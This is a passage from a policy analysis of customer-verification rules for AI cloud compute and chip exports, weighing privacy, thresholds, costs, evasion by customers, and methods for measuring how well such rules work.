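A cloud provider has to ask all its customers for information to learn which ones are foreign, so the 2024 proposal would have it collect payment details and IP addresses from Americans too. The Department would limit access to the records to employees who need them, and it asked for comments on deleting the data of customers who turn out to be American. It also expected the rule to be compatible with privacy laws such as the GDPR, because those laws would either not protect the information or allow an exception. This expectation was optimistic, since a duty under American law does not count as a "legal obligation" under the GDPR.

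Egan and Heim's scheme would collect more sensitive facts, including home addresses and identity numbers, but only from a small number of companies, most of which have already given the same facts to a bank. The scheme uses chip-hours and cluster type, so the provider would not read anyone's code or data. This answers the privacy objection well as long as the threshold stays high. If a government later lowered it to cover ordinary businesses, the scheme would have the same problem as the 2024 proposal and would collect more about each person.

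#### Losing customers to foreign clouds

Some commenters warned that foreign customers would leave American clouds. They were mainly worried about "special measures", which would let the Department restrict accounts from a whole country if many people there used American clouds for attacks. A customer in such a country might prefer a French or Chinese provider to an American one that could be ordered to drop it.

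Egan and Heim reply that American companies own most of the world's large data centers and that other countries need American chips, so the United States could set the standard first and persuade others to adopt it. But they expect a purely American scheme to weaken over time as customers who care about privacy move elsewhere. Heim and colleagues also think success depends on several countries adopting the same rules.

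The November 2026 rule has weakened this objection for restricted companies. One that leaves Virginia for Johor now enters territory that section 744.24 covers. But a German company that only wants to avoid the paperwork can still choose a European cloud, and the United States would lose the business without gaining any security.

#### Burden on small providers

The Department refused to exempt small providers because hackers could then use them. This reasoning is fair for hacking, which may need only one cheap server, but much weaker for AI training, because few small resellers have thousands of advanced chips.

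Egan and Heim's threshold automatically excludes small providers. GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million to train, and a provider that can win a contract of that size can afford a compliance team. Egan and Heim also suggest combining the two approaches, with a light identity check for all cloud customers and a full check for those near the AI threshold. This seems better than either approach alone, because the expensive ownership search would apply only to customers who could do great harm. The light check costs little per customer for all but the smallest providers, and those could adopt another company's program.

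#### Thresholds that are unclear or out of date

Under the 2024 proposal, the Department would decide later which training runs providers had to report, so providers could not tell from the proposal how many of their customers were affected. The Department could also change the threshold as technology advanced.

Egan and Heim also want a threshold that changes, but they expect few hard cases because most customers use either very little compute or a great deal. Large customers also have to negotiate for chips in advance, so a provider usually knows about a big job before it starts. These replies address the difficulty of applying a threshold but not of choosing one. Egan and Heim expected the compute used in training to double every six to 12 months. At that rate it would grow between eight and 64 times in three years, so a threshold fixed at GPT-4's level would cover many ordinary AI developers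 by now.

Regulators should also say whether they are counting a customer's total compute or only the largest single training run. Egan and Heim note that developing a model can take two to four times as much compute as the final training run, because developers experiment first. A provider that counts all of a customer's chip-hours could therefore overstate the size of that run fourfold.

#### Efficient and open models

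If developers find ways to train equally capable models with less compute, dangerous models will fall below the threshold. Open models make it even easier to stay below the threshold, because someone who downloads a finished model doesn't need to repeat the training and may adapt it on a handful of servers.

A regulator can lower the threshold, as Egan and Heim suggest, but each reduction means checking more customers who have done nothing suspicious. A lower threshold would still miss some weapons work that needs little compute. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, determined groups might get that much compute at home or from smugglers. A compute threshold can help a government identify who is training the largest new models, but it is poorly suited to finding people who misuse existing ones.

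#### Running models

Customer checks fit training fairly well because a training run uses many chips for weeks under a negotiated contract. They fit running a finished model less well, because that involves many small requests, each lasting seconds or minutes, and one chip can handle requests from many people at the same time. Egan and Heim left this use out of their 2023 scheme. The omission matters much more by 2026 because running models takes up a large share of AI compute.

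If an AI developer had a million subscribers who each paid $20 a month, a $39 identity check on every subscriber would cost $39 million, or about two months' subscription revenue. The checks might also miss a restricted company, which could spread its requests over 500 accounts in its employees' names.

The cloud provider can still check the developer, which usually rents its chips in large blocks. The developer can in turn check its heaviest users. Checking the top 1% of subscribers would mean 10,000 checks and cost $390,000. This would find a company that put all its work through one or two accounts, but not one that split the work across 500 accounts. To catch the latter, the developer would have to look for accounts that behave alike or pay from the same source, as banks and online stores already do to detect fraud.

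### Measuring whether a regime works

A regime's coverage is the share of the relevant compute to which its checks apply, and which compute is relevant depends on the regime's purpose. Suppose American companies control a million AI chips. They use 500,000 themselves, rent 300,000 to American customers, rent 150,000 in the United States to foreigners, and rent out the last 50,000 through foreign subsidiaries that serve only foreigners. A rule like the 2024 proposal would cover only the 150,000 chips rented in the United States to foreigners. If its purpose is to prevent foreign misuse of rented chips, the relevant chips are the 200,000 rented to foreigners, and coverage is 75%. If its purpose is to find every dangerous training run, all million chips are relevant, and coverage is 15%.

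The number of customers a regime refuses is a poor measure of how many bad ones it catches. Suppose 1,000 companies apply to buy chips, ten of them are smugglers, and the check catches 90% of smugglers but also refuses 5% of honest companies. It will refuse about 59 companies, of which nine are smugglers and 50 are honest.

At $100,000 each, the 1,000 checks cost $100 million, or $11 million for each smuggler caught. If every smuggler wanted 400 B200s, the checks would stop 3,600 chips at about $28,000 each, more than a third of the price of a chip. If a quick first look sent only the riskiest 200 companies for a full check, and eight of the ten smugglers were among them, the checks would catch 7.2 smugglers on average for $20 million, or $2.8 million each. This supports the commenters who asked the Department for risk-based checks, provided that smugglers cannot easily learn how to look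 low-risk.

The calculation should also include delays to honest customers. If the 50 wrongly refused companies each had an order as large as Merbau's and took six weeks to clear their names, they would lose about $43 million in total. A regulator should publish the typical delay and the delay for the slowest tenth of customers, since an average can hide a few companies that waited for months. It should also publish delays by country to show whether honest companies in Malaysia wait longer than similar ones in Norway.

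Customers change their behavior once a regime begins. They can split orders, use foreign clouds or hide their owners more carefully. A regime that catches 90% of smugglers in its first month may catch half as many a year later, so one evaluation at the start is not enough.

### Test purchases, file audits and before-and-after comparisons

#### Test purchases

In a test purchase, someone poses as a customer with a known problem and records what the seller does. This is the most direct way to measure how many bad customers get through, because the tester already knows which customers should be stopped. A good test would randomly assign sellers one of two versions of the same order, either from a company with a hidden Chinese parent or from a similar company with no such parent. It would measure both how often sellers miss smugglers and how often they wrongly refuse legitimate customers.

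Testers should cancel each order before it ships. BIS would also have to authorize the test, since the orders would contain false statements. Sixty test orders would be enough for a rough estimate. If sellers caught all sixty, the regulator could be 95% confident that sellers miss fewer than about 5% of such orders. The regulator could not be confident that the same rate applies to real smugglers, who may prepare better forgeries than the testers did.

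Nobody appears to have published a test of this kind for AI compute. Cloud providers would be the easiest to test first, because a tester could try to rent eight GPUs for an hour at little cost. Chip sellers are fewer and examine large orders closely, so they might soon recognize the test.

#### Audits of files

An auditor can instead take a random sample of completed checks and repeat them using other sources. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes a version in which exporters upload a report on every customer that buys more than a set number of chips in a year. Software would compare the reports with export licenses and shipping records, and flag any large customer that has no report. BIS staff would then read the high-risk files.

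Comparing the two sets of records is valuable because an exporter might otherwise report only the customers it had checked properly. But a complete file can still be false, and an auditor who looked only for missing papers would probably have approved Supermicro's file on Company-1. To detect this, the auditor would need to call the landlord, look at the electricity contract and trace some owners again.

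BIS has the power to review exporters' records, but the paper finds it unclear how systematically it does so. Among its own proposals, the paper rates thorough customer checks and usage audits "medium", meaning that a sophisticated buyer could evade them, and rates comparing a customer's stated use with its line of business "low". These ratings are the authors' judgments, not test results.

#### Before-and-after comparisons

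The November 2026 rule is well suited to a before-and-after comparison because it has a clear starting date and threshold. Researchers would need to know how many chips each restricted client could use at each data center on November 18, and again six months and a year later. They should compare the change with the growth in chips rented by unrestricted clients at the same sites. Otherwise they might mistake a general slowdown in the market for an effect of the rule.

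They could also compare the number of restricted clients just below and just above the threshold. Before the rule, these clients had no reason to prefer having 700 to 757 H100s over having 758 to 815. If the lower range later has 30 clients and the upper range has five, some clients have probably reduced or divided their use to avoid the threshold, like the bank customers who kept their deposits under $10,000.

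Customers may also move their computing to places the rule does not cover. If Chinese companies rent 20,000 fewer chips in Malaysia and 20,000 more in Virginia, the rule has changed where they compute but not how much. The Commerce Department cannot easily measure this shift without the identity checks it proposed in 2024.

As of December 2026, it is too early for such a comparison. The data may never exist unless BIS asks data centers for their November figures while they still have accurate records.

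### Repeated checks against a reusable credential

A reusable credential is worth its cost only if enough sellers use it. The questions about each order cost the same with or without one, so the comparison needs only the ownership search. Let s be what a seller pays to make that search itself, v what it pays to test a credential and screen the names in it, and F the yearly cost of issuing and supervising the credential. With n sellers a year, repeated searches cost n × s and the credential costs F + n × v. The credential is cheaper when

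n > F / (s − v).

At the prices assumed earlier, F is about $143,000 a year: $100,000 for the full check, $22,000 for renewals, $15,000 for repeat checks and second reviews, and perhaps $6,000 for supervision. We also assume that a seller spends $1,000 on testing the credential and screening the names.

| Cost of a seller's own search | Sellers needed, ignoring delays | Sellers needed if reuse saves a week on every order after the first |
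|---:|---:|---:|
| $11,000 | 15 | 2 |
| $50,000 | 3 | 2 |
| $100,000 | 2 | 2 |

If sellers now make cheap searches, a customer must buy from 15 sellers for the credential to break even, and hardly any customer buys from that many in a year. If each seller would otherwise make a search as thorough as the issuer's, two sellers are enough. For a customer with four sellers, the credential saves money once a seller's own search costs more than $36,750. Whether the credential saves money therefore depends mostly on how thorough a check the law requires. The vague word "sufficient" in Note 3 lets sellers choose the $11,000 search, which makes it harder to sell them a better one.

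The last column includes the cost of waiting. A $30 million order loses about $144,000 in value each week, so saving one week on the second order is enough to pay for the credential. A $1 million order loses only about $4,800 a week. With the $11,000 search, a customer placing orders that size would need ten sellers to break even, and would do better to send each seller the same folder of documents.

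If sellers repeat the search for every order, a credential could break even with fewer sellers than the table shows. Two sellers with three orders each a year, for example, make six searches. If sellers keep their own files up to date, the credential could need more sellers to break even, because each seller's second search costs much less than its first.

The costs are different for small cloud customers. Suppose a simple identity credential costs $50 to issue and $1 to accept, and a provider's own check costs $39, as the Bureau estimates. The credential then saves money once a second provider accepts it. It would be enough for the blogger in Brazil, whose provider only needs to know who he is, but it would not include the ownership search needed for a company like Merbau.
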